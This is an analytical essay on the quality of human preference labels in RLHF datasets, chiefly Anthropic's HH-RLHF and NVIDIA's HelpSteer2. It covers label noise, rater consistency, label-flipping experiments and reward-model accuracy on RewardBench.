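Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach to OpenAI's close supervision. In 2022 it collected about 162,000 comparisons of chatbot responses, two and a half times as many as OpenAI's 2020 set, and did little to check the labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a return comparable to a smaller set with more validation and filtering. They didn't test this, because they never collected the smaller set. But Anthropic published its data, known as HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), and other researchers have flipped some of its labels, removed others and retrained reward models on the result. These experiments come much closer than OpenAI's two studies to isolating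 the effect of wrong labels, because the texts and the model stay the same.

### A crowd of about twenty people

Anthropic's crowdworkers held text conversations with a 52-billion-parameter language model, which gave two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for advice or for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful response, which then counted as the worse one. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

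About 80% of the data came from US workers with the "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The rest came from Upwork. On Mechanical Turk, the team reviewed only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge responses well. Writing was also easier to spot-check than judgment. The team banned a few workers for very poor work but never selected anyone by agreement rate.

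The crowd was therefore quite small. Averaging over 162,000 labels removes much of the random error, but if about twenty people supplied most of the labels, the data still contains any habits they shared.

The comparisons came in three batches. The first had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons of responses from the initial model. For the second, Anthropic used best-of-N sampling to get better responses and collected 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. For the third, workers made 22,000 helpfulness comparisons while talking to policies that the team retrained roughly every week. Workers also marked how strong each preference was, and the team dropped the comparisons with the weakest rating and weighted the rest equally.

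In *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with feedback from an AI system.

### What 63% agreement is worth

Bai and colleagues measured their agreement with their workers only afterward, on about 320 comparisons. They agreed about 63% of the time, which they called poor. OpenAI's figure for its 2020 training set was 73%. Anthropic's sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

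If researchers and workers were equally accurate and made independent errors, 63% agreement would mean that each picked the better response about 75% of the time. Whether the remaining 25% of choices were errors depends on what the labels were for. A worker who valued warmth and a researcher who valued detail could disagree about which response was more helpful even if both were careful. Under Coyne's extension model, the worker would be wrong, but if the labels are evidence of what ordinary users like, the worker's choice is as good as the researcher's.

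By the (1 − 2e)² rule, a label from HH-RLHF carries about a third as much information as one of OpenAI's summarization labels. All 162,000 would then be worth about 52,000 of OpenAI's labels, somewhat fewer than the 64,832 OpenAI collected. This estimate is rough because sampling error alone could put the fraction anywhere from an eighth to three-fifths, and because it assumes that both companies' researchers were equally consistent and their comparisons equally hard. Anthropic's approach would have yielded more information per dollar if its labels cost less than a third as much as OpenAI's, but Bai and colleagues give no prices.

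Anthropic's researchers do report one result in favor of crowd labels. Their largest reward model learned from the workers' labels, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This should happen when a model averages over many labels with random errors. The same model also scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written. Another team had reported an average human score of 75% on that set.

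The reward model's worst mistakes on that set were three cases in which it confidently preferred a thorough, well-written answer containing misleading information to one that admitted ignorance. The workers made similar choices, often preferring responses with web links that didn't work. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. More labels from the same workers would have trained the model to prefer responses with broken links more reliably.

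### How much the later labels added

Bai and colleagues found that reward-model accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data added about the same number of percentage points. These gains came on top of earlier training on votes from StackExchange and Reddit and on comparisons from Wikipedia, according to the survey of how developers use preference data in *Decoding Alignment* (2025).

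On such a curve, most of the benefit comes early. Shen and colleagues found that 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, was enough to reach 95% of the full set's accuracy. The remaining labels still helped. If the final accuracy is 70%, then 95% of it is 66.5%, and since guessing gives 50%, the remaining labels supplied about a sixth of the model's improvement over guessing. That is between one and two points per doubling of the data, similar to the 1.1 points that OpenAI measured for summaries.

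The later labels may matter even less for the policy. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained reward models on about 120,000 HH-RLHF pairs and on random subsets, then trained policies with each. With Llama 2 as the base model, a random 40% of the pairs did as well as the full set. With Mistral 7B, a random 60% did slightly better. The researchers picked the best-performing subset size for each model, which favors the subsets a little, but there is no sign that the last 50,000 labels improved either policy.

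Like Anthropic, Meta relied on a large volume of labels, but at a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than one million comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. As Meta's chatbot improved, the share of pairs that labelers rated as nearly equal rose sharply, so each new batch was harder to label well. According to Shen and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy still kept improving with up to 2.9 million examples. That total presumably includes public datasets. Neither company reported what the same money would have achieved with fewer, better-checked labels.

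### Flipping labels on purpose

When Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random, reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost the most accuracy. The largest loss was 21%, for a model based on Llama 2 with 30% of the labels flipped. If that model's best accuracy was about 70%, it fell to 55%, not far above guessing. The chat version of Llama 2 lost only 7%, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF with the original labels.

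In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test using a base model with 3 billion parameters and three datasets: HH-RLHF, the AI-labeled UltraFeedback, and the heavily curated Skywork-Reward. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary reward models by the share of training labels flipped.

| Training data | Tested on | None flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
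|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Its own test set | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Its own test set | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

On RewardBench, the curated data scores 17 points higher than HH-RLHF with the original labels. The lead shrinks to under 4 points when a fifth of the labels in both sets are flipped, and disappears when two-fifths are. In this test, well-chosen prompts and answers therefore helped little unless the labels were also right. HH-RLHF's score hardly changes, perhaps because the little a model learns from it about RewardBench's questions is coarse enough to survive many wrong labels.

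*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels in HH-RLHF at rates from 0 to 50%. The smaller of its two models stayed above 61% accuracy at rates up to 30%. Swapping 10% of labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points, which few developers would notice, but it flipped the model's preference on 11% of pairs. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank with every increase in the swap rate. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, the model ranked answers by length rather than scoring them randomly.

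Unlike these tests, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) trained a policy on flipped labels, for Reddit summaries and for the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. The researchers first trained a large "gold" reward model on the human labels and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model then generated pairs of answers, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers corrupted between 5 and 50% of those labels. They trained the small model on the result with DPO, which needs no separate reward model, and counted how often its new answers scored higher than its old ones under the gold model.

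This win rate fell from the start, but by less than 10 points for each additional 10 points of error up to an error rate of 30%. Above 40%, each additional 10 points of error reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at an error rate of 45% and did harm at 50%.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of labeling error: labels flipped at random, errors that become more likely when two answers have similar scores, and errors caused by adding random noise to the scores. At equal error rates, all three did about the same damage, and the researchers concluded that only the rate matters. But all three are random, and none makes labelers consistently prefer a confident false answer, so the experiment did not test the shared errors that more labels cannot fix.

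### Why the studies disagree about how much noise is tolerable

Shen and colleagues call reward models "extremely noise invariant", while Gao and colleagues call the trained policy highly sensitive to noise. The two results are mostly compatible.

First, the two experiments count errors from different starting points. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so an error rate of 30% in Gao's experiment means 30% in total. HH-RLHF already contained wrong labels before Shen and colleagues flipped any. If a quarter were already wrong, flipping 30% at random brings the total to 40% rather than 55%, because some flips correct an existing error (0.25 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.30). That is about where the policies in Gao's experiment began to deteriorate quickly, and it may be why HH-RLHF did worst in Shen's. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF started with more noise, since its predicted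 probabilities collapsed toward 50% sooner than those of most of the other datasets.

Some papers also use "noise" to mean labels that were replaced with random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better", scored 76% on RewardBench when half of its labels were random, compared with 84% without noise. If the labels were choices between two answers, half of the random ones would be right by luck, so only 25% of all the labels would be wrong.

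Errors in the test set also hide part of the loss in accuracy. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly scores 70%, and one that ranks 80% correctly scores 65%, so a real decline of 10 points shows up as only 5.

Wrong labels affect the scores a reward model gives two answers more than the order it ranks them in. If 90% of careful labels would favor answer A over the other answer, 66% still favor it after 30% of labels are flipped. A reward model with enough data ranks A first in both cases, so its accuracy is unchanged, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66. At β = 1, a policy that initially produced both answers equally often then gives A 66% of the time instead of 90%. Raising β to about 3.3 would make up for this, but it would also magnify the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues tried the opposite, a stronger penalty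 for moving away from the starting model. It generally didn't help and sometimes made things worse, as one would expect when the gaps are already too small.

The reward model's calibration, meaning how well its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, is a poor measure of this damage. Shen and colleagues found that calibration improved with noise. On UltraFeedback, the average error fell from 0.18 to 0.09 when they flipped 30% of the labels. A model that gives every pair a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless, so the size of the score gaps is a better sign of noisy labels.

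### Looking for errors that are already there

Real labeling errors probably aren't random, unlike those researchers inject. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the content and on how the two answers compare, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Researchers have to find real errors before they can study them.

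Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their scores for every pair. On about 25% of the training pairs, the average score was higher for the answer the worker had rejected, even though all ten models had been trained on the worker's label. The scores matched the label by a wide margin on a request for a singer's home address, where refusing scored 9.2 points higher than answering. Many pairs were close to ties, such as the two responses to a user who wanted help planning a running routine: "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

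Wang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by how strongly the ten models supported the label and trained new reward models on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the least support did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. Those trained on the next two tenths were about 50% accurate, and nearly all the useful information came from the remaining 60% of the data. When the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest tenths, models trained on them improved.

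This evidence is partly circular. Training on pairs whose labels contradict what a model has learned will teach the opposite, and flipping those labels will reinforce what the model learned. As an outside check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the held-out pairs. Its labels matched the workers' on 96% of the 500 pairs with the strongest support, 54% of those with support near zero and 16% of the 500 with the weakest. Many of the suspect labels were therefore probably wrong, though GPT-4 may share some biases with reward models, such as favoring long answers.

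These errors seem to be partly systematic. Ordinary training gave the best accuracy on the workers' own held-out labels, while the corrected versions were steadier on GPT-4's labels. If the workers' errors were purely random, a model could learn nothing from them, and one that was better at predicting the right answers would also be better at predicting the workers' labels. The workers apparently had consistent preferences that GPT-4 did not share. Whether these preferences count as errors again depends on what the labels are for.

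Correcting the labels also helped the policy. Without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, training became unstable in its later stages with the ordinary reward model but stayed steady with reward models trained on corrected labels. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policies trained with these models improved clearly on harmful requests and less on ordinary ones, but the test used only about 100 prompts of each kind.

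Lin and colleagues removed pairs instead of correcting them. They trained a reward model on all their HH-RLHF pairs, then kept the pairs with the largest score gaps, regardless of which answer the worker had chosen. This removes near-ties more than wrong labels. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answer to the workers' chosen answer in the test data. Brackets show the share of pairs used.

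| Base model | Before policy training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset of clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44% | 65% | 62% (70%) | 70% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 80% | 80% (40%) | 90% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 64% | 69% (60%) | 75% (50%) |

Reward models trained on only the clear pairs, about half the data, gave better policies than those trained on all of it. The two groups ranked test pairs about equally well, but the models trained on clear pairs gave the chosen answers higher probabilities. Some of the improvement may therefore come from larger score gaps, which push the policy harder in the same direction. A developer could get that part of the improvement by raising β. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with a different filter. Their policy did better with a reward model trained on the easiest-to-learn half of HH-RLHF than with one trained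 on the full set.

Two earlier findings seem to contradict this. Stiennon and colleagues lost accuracy when they removed low-confidence labels, and *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* found that a labeling budget is best spent on close pairs. Both studies probably had cleaner labels on those pairs than HH-RLHF does, because the first used supervised labelers and the second used a program. A correct label on a close pair shows the model a distinction it hasn't learned, but labels that are little better than guesses, as in HH-RLHF, mostly add noise.

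Gao and colleagues' simulation supports this reading. Removing the pairs with small score gaps helped when errors were concentrated there, even though it discarded over half of the data, but did nothing when errors fell at random. Filtering too strictly hurt in every case. Their filter used the gold model's scores, which determine the correct labels, so a realistic filter, which lacks them, does less well. *PLC-DPO* (2026) flipped 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback and estimated, during training, how likely each label was to be wrong. The estimate was higher for a flipped pair than for an untouched one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent reward model also disagreed with 23% of the original labels on 8,000 held-out pairs, which suggests that the untouched data contained errors too.

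Wang, Lin and Zhang got more out of labels that Anthropic had already paid for. They all needed a reward model trained on the larger set to decide which pairs to correct or keep, so none of these filters shows that a project could have bought half as many labels.

### Labelers who contradict themselves

All of these methods assume there is a right label to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that the labeler always has a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may give a very different answer a few months later.

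HH-RLHF can't easily show whether raters are consistent, because a test needs the same person to judge the same thing twice, and widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets with repeats. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful a prompt was, both on 100-point scales. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 contradictions they found on identical PRISM items as cases like this one, where the rater had no reason to have a view. In another 14, the rater could reasonably have seen the response in two ways. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model was rated 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

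It is unclear how common this is. In PRISM, ratings differed by at least 15 points on 20% of near-identical pairs, but the paper also reports that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of them. Both can be true only if a few consistent people rated many of the pairs or if the second figure leaves some people out. The PluriHarms results are easier to interpret. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. But these results come from only three pairs of prompts, and some raters may have seen real differences between the wordings.

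Raters who were less consistent than the median also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If that pattern holds generally, careless or uncertain labelers make a model more permissive, and adding more such labelers doesn't help. But part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will look reliable on this scale whether or not they have thought harder about their ratings.

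Screening raters before hiring them wouldn't solve the problem. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which also persisted among raters who passed attention checks. To find inconsistent raters, a project would have to repeat some items and see who contradicts themselves. Repeating items would still miss workers who consistently apply a different standard, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". HH-RLHF could have many such workers, since they supplied their own definitions.

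Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They did not train a reward model, so it is still unclear whether removing inconsistent raters would improve one.

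## HelpSteer2 and its ten thousand pairs

Each pair in HH-RLHF carries one worker's choice, so the data can't show which choices other people would have disputed. In June 2024, NVIDIA released a much smaller set in which at least three people had rated every response. A reward model trained on its 10,681 pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench. The same base model trained on HH-RLHF, which has about fifteen times as many pairs, scored 73.9%. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a gain in efficiency. The gain in test score is large, but the set took far more human work than the number of pairs suggests, and the raters were not experts.

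### How NVIDIA built the set

HelpSteer2 is the successor to *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which used about 200 US raters hired through Scale AI, the vendor OpenAI had used in 2019. A single NVIDIA model wrote four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, and one person scored each response. After filtering, 37,120 rated responses remained.

Both versions use the same five scores, each from 0 to 4: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity of language, and verbosity. The guidelines describe every level in words. A helpfulness score of 3, for instance, means the response is mostly what the user wanted but could be better. Raters score each response by itself, so a preference between two responses has to come from the difference in their scores.

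HelpSteer2 took more than 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and drew evenly from each. They had a language model grade every prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, and sampled the most complex prompts at twice the rate of the others. About 29% of the prompts were conversations with several turns.

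Each prompt got two responses from different sources. Five NVIDIA models and one Mistral model wrote most of them, and Scale AI's workers wrote 5.9%. Under the old system, all the responses to a prompt came from one model and tended to resemble each other. The new pairs differed more, and the standard deviation of the helpfulness scores rose from 0.98 to 1.27.

About 1,000 US raters worked on HelpSteer2. Scale AI recruited them for fluent English, not subject knowledge, and screened and reviewed them. Because the raters lacked coding expertise, the researchers removed prompts containing code, and the guidelines required raters to skip any task that involved writing or understanding more than trivial code. The researchers also removed non-English prompts. HelpSteer2 is therefore a crowd-labeled set with unusually heavy checking, and its results don't measure what specialists would add.

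Three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth needed the extra two. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed most. Scale AI had at least two people review each annotation, and it removed raters who consistently disagreed with others or whom it considered untrustworthy. Finally, the researchers dropped the roughly 10% of items on which the three remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. Together, these stages removed about half of the annotations.

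### Why agreement rose

Wang, Dong and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that suits graded scores. It compares the average squared difference between two raters with the difference that chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed squared difference / squared difference expected by chance)

A disagreement of 4 points therefore counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of 1 point.

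| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After removing disputed items | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

These values can't be compared with the kappas of about 0.5 for OpenAI's summaries, because weighted kappa gives credit for near misses. With scores as spread out as HelpSteer2's, two raters whose helpfulness scores always differed by exactly one point would reach about 0.69.

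A more serious problem is that discarding ratings because they disagree raises kappa by construction. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by flipping coins, at least three must give the same answer, so keeping the three answers that agree most produces perfect agreement from answers that contain no information.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree with scores from 0 to 4. If three people pick their scores at random, keeping only the items on which the scores differ by 2 points or less leaves about 52% of the items and raises the weighted kappa from zero to 0.50. NVIDIA's final filter removed only 10% of the items, so its raters were clearly not guessing, but some of the rise in kappa comes from this effect.

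The rise from 0.706 to 0.791 came entirely from filtering the data, since nobody rated anything again. The filter used only the helpfulness ratings, so agreement improved unevenly across the attributes. Kappa rose by 0.08 or 0.09 for helpfulness and for correctness, which closely tracks helpfulness in this dataset (the correlation is 0.94), but by only 0.01 for complexity and verbosity.

The earlier step, from 0.465 to 0.706, is harder to interpret. During collection, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as a prompt with unclear instructions. This may well have made people rate more consistently. But the step also includes keeping the three closest ratings and removing raters who disagreed with others, and the researchers don't separate the effects.

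A later release of data from the same project shows that selecting among judgments, without changing any, can greatly raise agreement between raters. The raters had also stated which response they preferred and how strongly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for these raw preferences. Keeping the three most similar judgments per pair and dropping pairs with widely spread judgments raised it to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average rounded to a tie raised it to 0.878.

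The final kappa therefore measures how consistent the surviving labels are, not how reliable the raters would be on new responses. It also can't be used to estimate the information per label, because that would require independent errors, and ratings chosen for their similarity are not independent. Selection also doesn't remove a bias that most raters share. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or raters may have favored what they read last. The researchers could not tell which, and agreement figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

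HelpSteer2 looks better than the first HelpSteer on length, a shared bias that affected OpenAI's summaries. The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity fell from 0.26 to 0.06, and that between helpfulness and the number of characters fell from 0.20 to 0.08. This is probably mostly because the responses were three times as long on average, so being too short was less often the problem. Asking about verbosity separately may also have helped, but the first HelpSteer did that too.

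### Four datasets on one base model

The researchers compared datasets by training reward models from the same base model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used the two HelpSteer sets, HH-RLHF, and Open Assistant, a set of conversations that volunteers around the world wrote and rated. RewardBench's main score is the average of four categories. Chat compares good responses with bad ones, and Chat-Hard compares great responses with merely good ones. Safety tests whether the model scores a refusal higher when a request is unsafe, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code.

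| Training data | Main score | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 66.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| First HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 67.7% |

On easy comparisons, models trained on the large sets did as well as the HelpSteer2 model or slightly better. The HelpSteer2 model's biggest lead over both of them was in Chat-Hard, where the HH-RLHF model was barely better than guessing. That fits HelpSteer2's purpose, since its raters mostly had to separate good responses from excellent ones.

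In Reasoning, a category full of code, the reward model trained on HelpSteer2 beat the one trained on HH-RLHF by 25 points. HelpSteer2's raters saw almost no code, so careful labeling of code can't be the reason. Llama 3 had presumably learned a good deal about correct code before reward training. Helpfulness and correctness scores are nearly the same in HelpSteer2, so training on it may have taught the reward model to use that knowledge. OpenAI's 2019 style tasks may also have needed few labels because the model already had the relevant knowledge. The HelpSteer2 paper suggests that learning to value factual correctness carried over to reasoning.

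The last column covers older test sets, an optional fifth category in RewardBench. HelpSteer2 came last here, 2.3 points behind HH-RLHF. Wang, Dong and colleagues left the category out of their main score partly because two of its four parts come from Anthropic's data, which gives a model trained on HH-RLHF an advantage. They also suspect that many of the labels are wrong, because even models trained on some of these datasets have trouble exceeding 70% on them.

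Those objections are fair, but they don't fully explain away the result. Random errors in the test labels would shrink a true 15-point lead but not reverse it. The first HelpSteer had no advantage from being tested on its own kind of data, and it still beat HelpSteer2 by 1.2 points. The four datasets are about equally good on these older human judgments, so HelpSteer2's lead holds for the kind of comparison in RewardBench's main categories, not for predicting human choices in general.

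### What else differed between the sets

The four runs shared a base model but little else. The most important difference is probably the texts they were trained on. HH-RLHF contains responses from Anthropic's models of 2021 and 2022, while RewardBench mostly tests reward models on responses from newer models. Even with accurate labels, a reward model can't learn what separates two strong answers to the same question if its training data contains no such pairs.

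The first HelpSteer is the closest comparison, because it had the same vendor, the same five scores and most of the same guidelines as HelpSteer2. A reward model trained on it scored almost 23 points lower. Having one rater per response instead of three surely lowered the score somewhat. But all of its responses also came from one older model, and its prompts were single-turn business tasks, such as summarizing or extracting information from a supplied document, and were more than three times as long as HelpSteer2's. The 55% score on Reasoning is probably due more to the lack of reasoning tasks in the data than to noisy labels.

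The HelpSteer2 model was trained by regression to predict the five scores directly, with squared error as the loss. HH-RLHF can't be used this way because it records only which response a worker chose. HelpSteer2 argues that scores give the model more information than choices do, and that predicting verbosity separately keeps it from confusing length with quality.

The five predicted scores must then be combined into one. In the version they published later that year, Wang, Dong and colleagues report searching for the best weights on RewardBench, in steps of 0.01. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the best weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. Tuning the weights on the benchmark inflates the score, but the inflation is probably small compared with a lead of 15 points, since using helpfulness alone lowered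 the score of a larger, 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA model by 1.0 point. That larger model led the RewardBench ranking on June 12, 2024, with a score of 92.0%.

The training settings also favored HelpSteer2. The researchers tried five learning rates, which control how much each update changes the model, chose the best for their own data, and used the same settings for the other datasets. Each update used 128 examples, so two passes through HelpSteer2 took roughly 320 updates and one pass through HH-RLHF roughly 1,250. A rate that suits a short run may not suit one four times as long. Tuning the rate separately for each dataset would probably have raised the other scores somewhat, though it is hard to believe it would have closed a 15-point gap.

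HelpSteer2 also overlapped slightly with the test. RewardBench's maintainer later found 42 HelpSteer2 prompts that shared at least seven consecutive words with a test prompt, often just a stock opening like "I want you to act as a novelist". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues retrained their later model without those prompts, and its score fell from 93.7% to 93.3%.

### Ten thousand pairs, a hundred thousand ratings

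The ten thousand pairs required many more individual annotations. The dataset has 21,362 responses with three retained ratings each, or about 64,000 ratings. If about half of all annotations were discarded, people produced roughly 128,000. An average of 3.41 raters per response gives a lower total, about 81,000, including the 10% of items removed at the end. Perhaps that average leaves out work that Scale AI had already rejected.

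Rating both responses to a prompt takes about as much reading as choosing between them, so two ratings count as one pairwise judgment. The HelpSteer2 figures in the last two rows are estimates on that basis.

| | HelpSteer2 | HH-RLHF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the dataset | 10,681 | 162,000 | 1 to 15 |
| Judgments of pairs kept | 32,000 | 162,000 | 1 to 5 |
| Judgments of pairs collected | 40,000 to 64,000 | 162,000 | 1 to 2.5–4 |

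Anthropic's dataset has fifteen times as many pairs as HelpSteer2 but perhaps only three times as many human judgments, and the gap in hours of work could be smaller still. HelpSteer2's raters gave each response five scores, ticked boxes for specific faults, and then compared the two responses and explained their preference in about 500 characters. At least two reviewers then looked at each annotation. But Anthropic's workers had to write their half of every conversation. Neither company has published the hours, and Scale AI did not want NVIDIA to disclose what it paid, so outsiders can't tell which dataset cost more.

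HelpSteer2 scored better than the first HelpSteer, but with more human work on fewer responses. It covers 21,362 responses, compared with 37,120 in the first, and retains about 1.7 times as many individual ratings.

With the same effort, NVIDIA could have collected one rating each for 64,000 responses, which usually yields more information than several ratings each for fewer responses when errors are random. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose several raters per response because early trials suggested that agreement was crucial for training, but they give no figures from those trials and never trained on a larger set with single ratings. With 1,000 people on the project, collecting several ratings per response may still have been worthwhile as a way to find careless raters.

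### Preferences from the same raters

HelpSteer2-Preference, released in October 2024, lets researchers check two of these explanations, the training method and the filtering. It contains the preferences that raters gave in the same sitting as their scores. NVIDIA had held these back because it lacked the resources to test them. Raters had to choose a side and say whether the better response was slightly better, better or much better. The guidelines told them to prefer the shorter response if they couldn't separate the two in any other way. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

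Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could now compare regression with Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and responses. They also tried two ways of using the strength of a preference, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". If the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the losses are:

ordinary: −ln P(gap)

margin: −ln P(gap − m)

scaled: −m × ln P(gap)

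Here P is the Bradley-Terry formula. The margin loss requires a bigger gap between the two scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, which the researchers introduced, has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. If the model already scores the preferred response 1 point higher and the raters called it much better, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. Raters probably make more mistakes on slight preferences, so the scaled loss also gives less weight to the least reliable labels.

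The base model this time was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a newer model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on five scores | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

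The best regression model and the best model trained only on preferences are practically tied. With nearly 3,000 test questions, chance alone shifts a score by about half a point, and the researchers picked each model's best checkpoint by its RewardBench score. Regression therefore explains at most a point or two of HelpSteer2's lead over HH-RLHF. The five separate scores don't seem to explain any of it, since helpfulness alone did slightly better than all five. (The data can't show whether asking for five scores made the raters think harder about helpfulness.)

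Changing the base model mattered more than changing the method. Regression on the same five scores gave 88.8% with Llama 3 and 92.4% with Llama 3.1 Instruct. A developer who compares published scores from different base models could easily mistake a gain of that size for the effect of better labels.

Combining both kinds of label gave the best result in the table, and a further adjustment of the model's weights brought it to 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 models on October 1, 2024. The preferences added information that the scores lacked. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one response. When the researchers instead derived the second-stage preferences from the helpfulness scores, the result was 92.9%, no better than regression alone.

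The written explanations were less useful. Models trained on the raters' explanations to compare the two responses in writing before naming the better one scored 88.1%, while models of the same kind trained only to name the better one scored 90.0%. Writing the explanations must have taken much of the raters' time. The explanations may have made raters more careful or their work easier to review, but they didn't improve the reward model directly.

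The filters did help. The researchers repeated their 93.7% run with different parts of the selection undone:

| Labels used | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Three most similar judgments, disputed pairs removed | 93.7% |
| Three most similar judgments, disputed pairs included | 92.7% |
| All judgments, disputed pairs included | 92.3% |

This is the cleanest test of label quality in the project, because the prompts, responses, raters and base model stay the same. The researchers take it as support for their belief that a smaller, cleaner dataset beats a larger, noisier one. The difference is only 1.4 points, but the unfiltered model made about a fifth more mistakes. However, the result rests on single runs, and the smaller dataset is only about a tenth smaller. The comparison also measures only the effect of the last layer of checking, since Scale AI's reviews and the clearer guidelines had already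 improved all three versions.

OpenAI's 2020 team lost accuracy by filtering, but it removed labels that the labelers were unsure about, which were often still correct. NVIDIA removed pairs on which several people clearly disagreed, and averaging their judgments may not show which response is better. A project can identify those pairs only by paying for several judgments of each pair, so it again has to spend money on labelers before it can train on less data.

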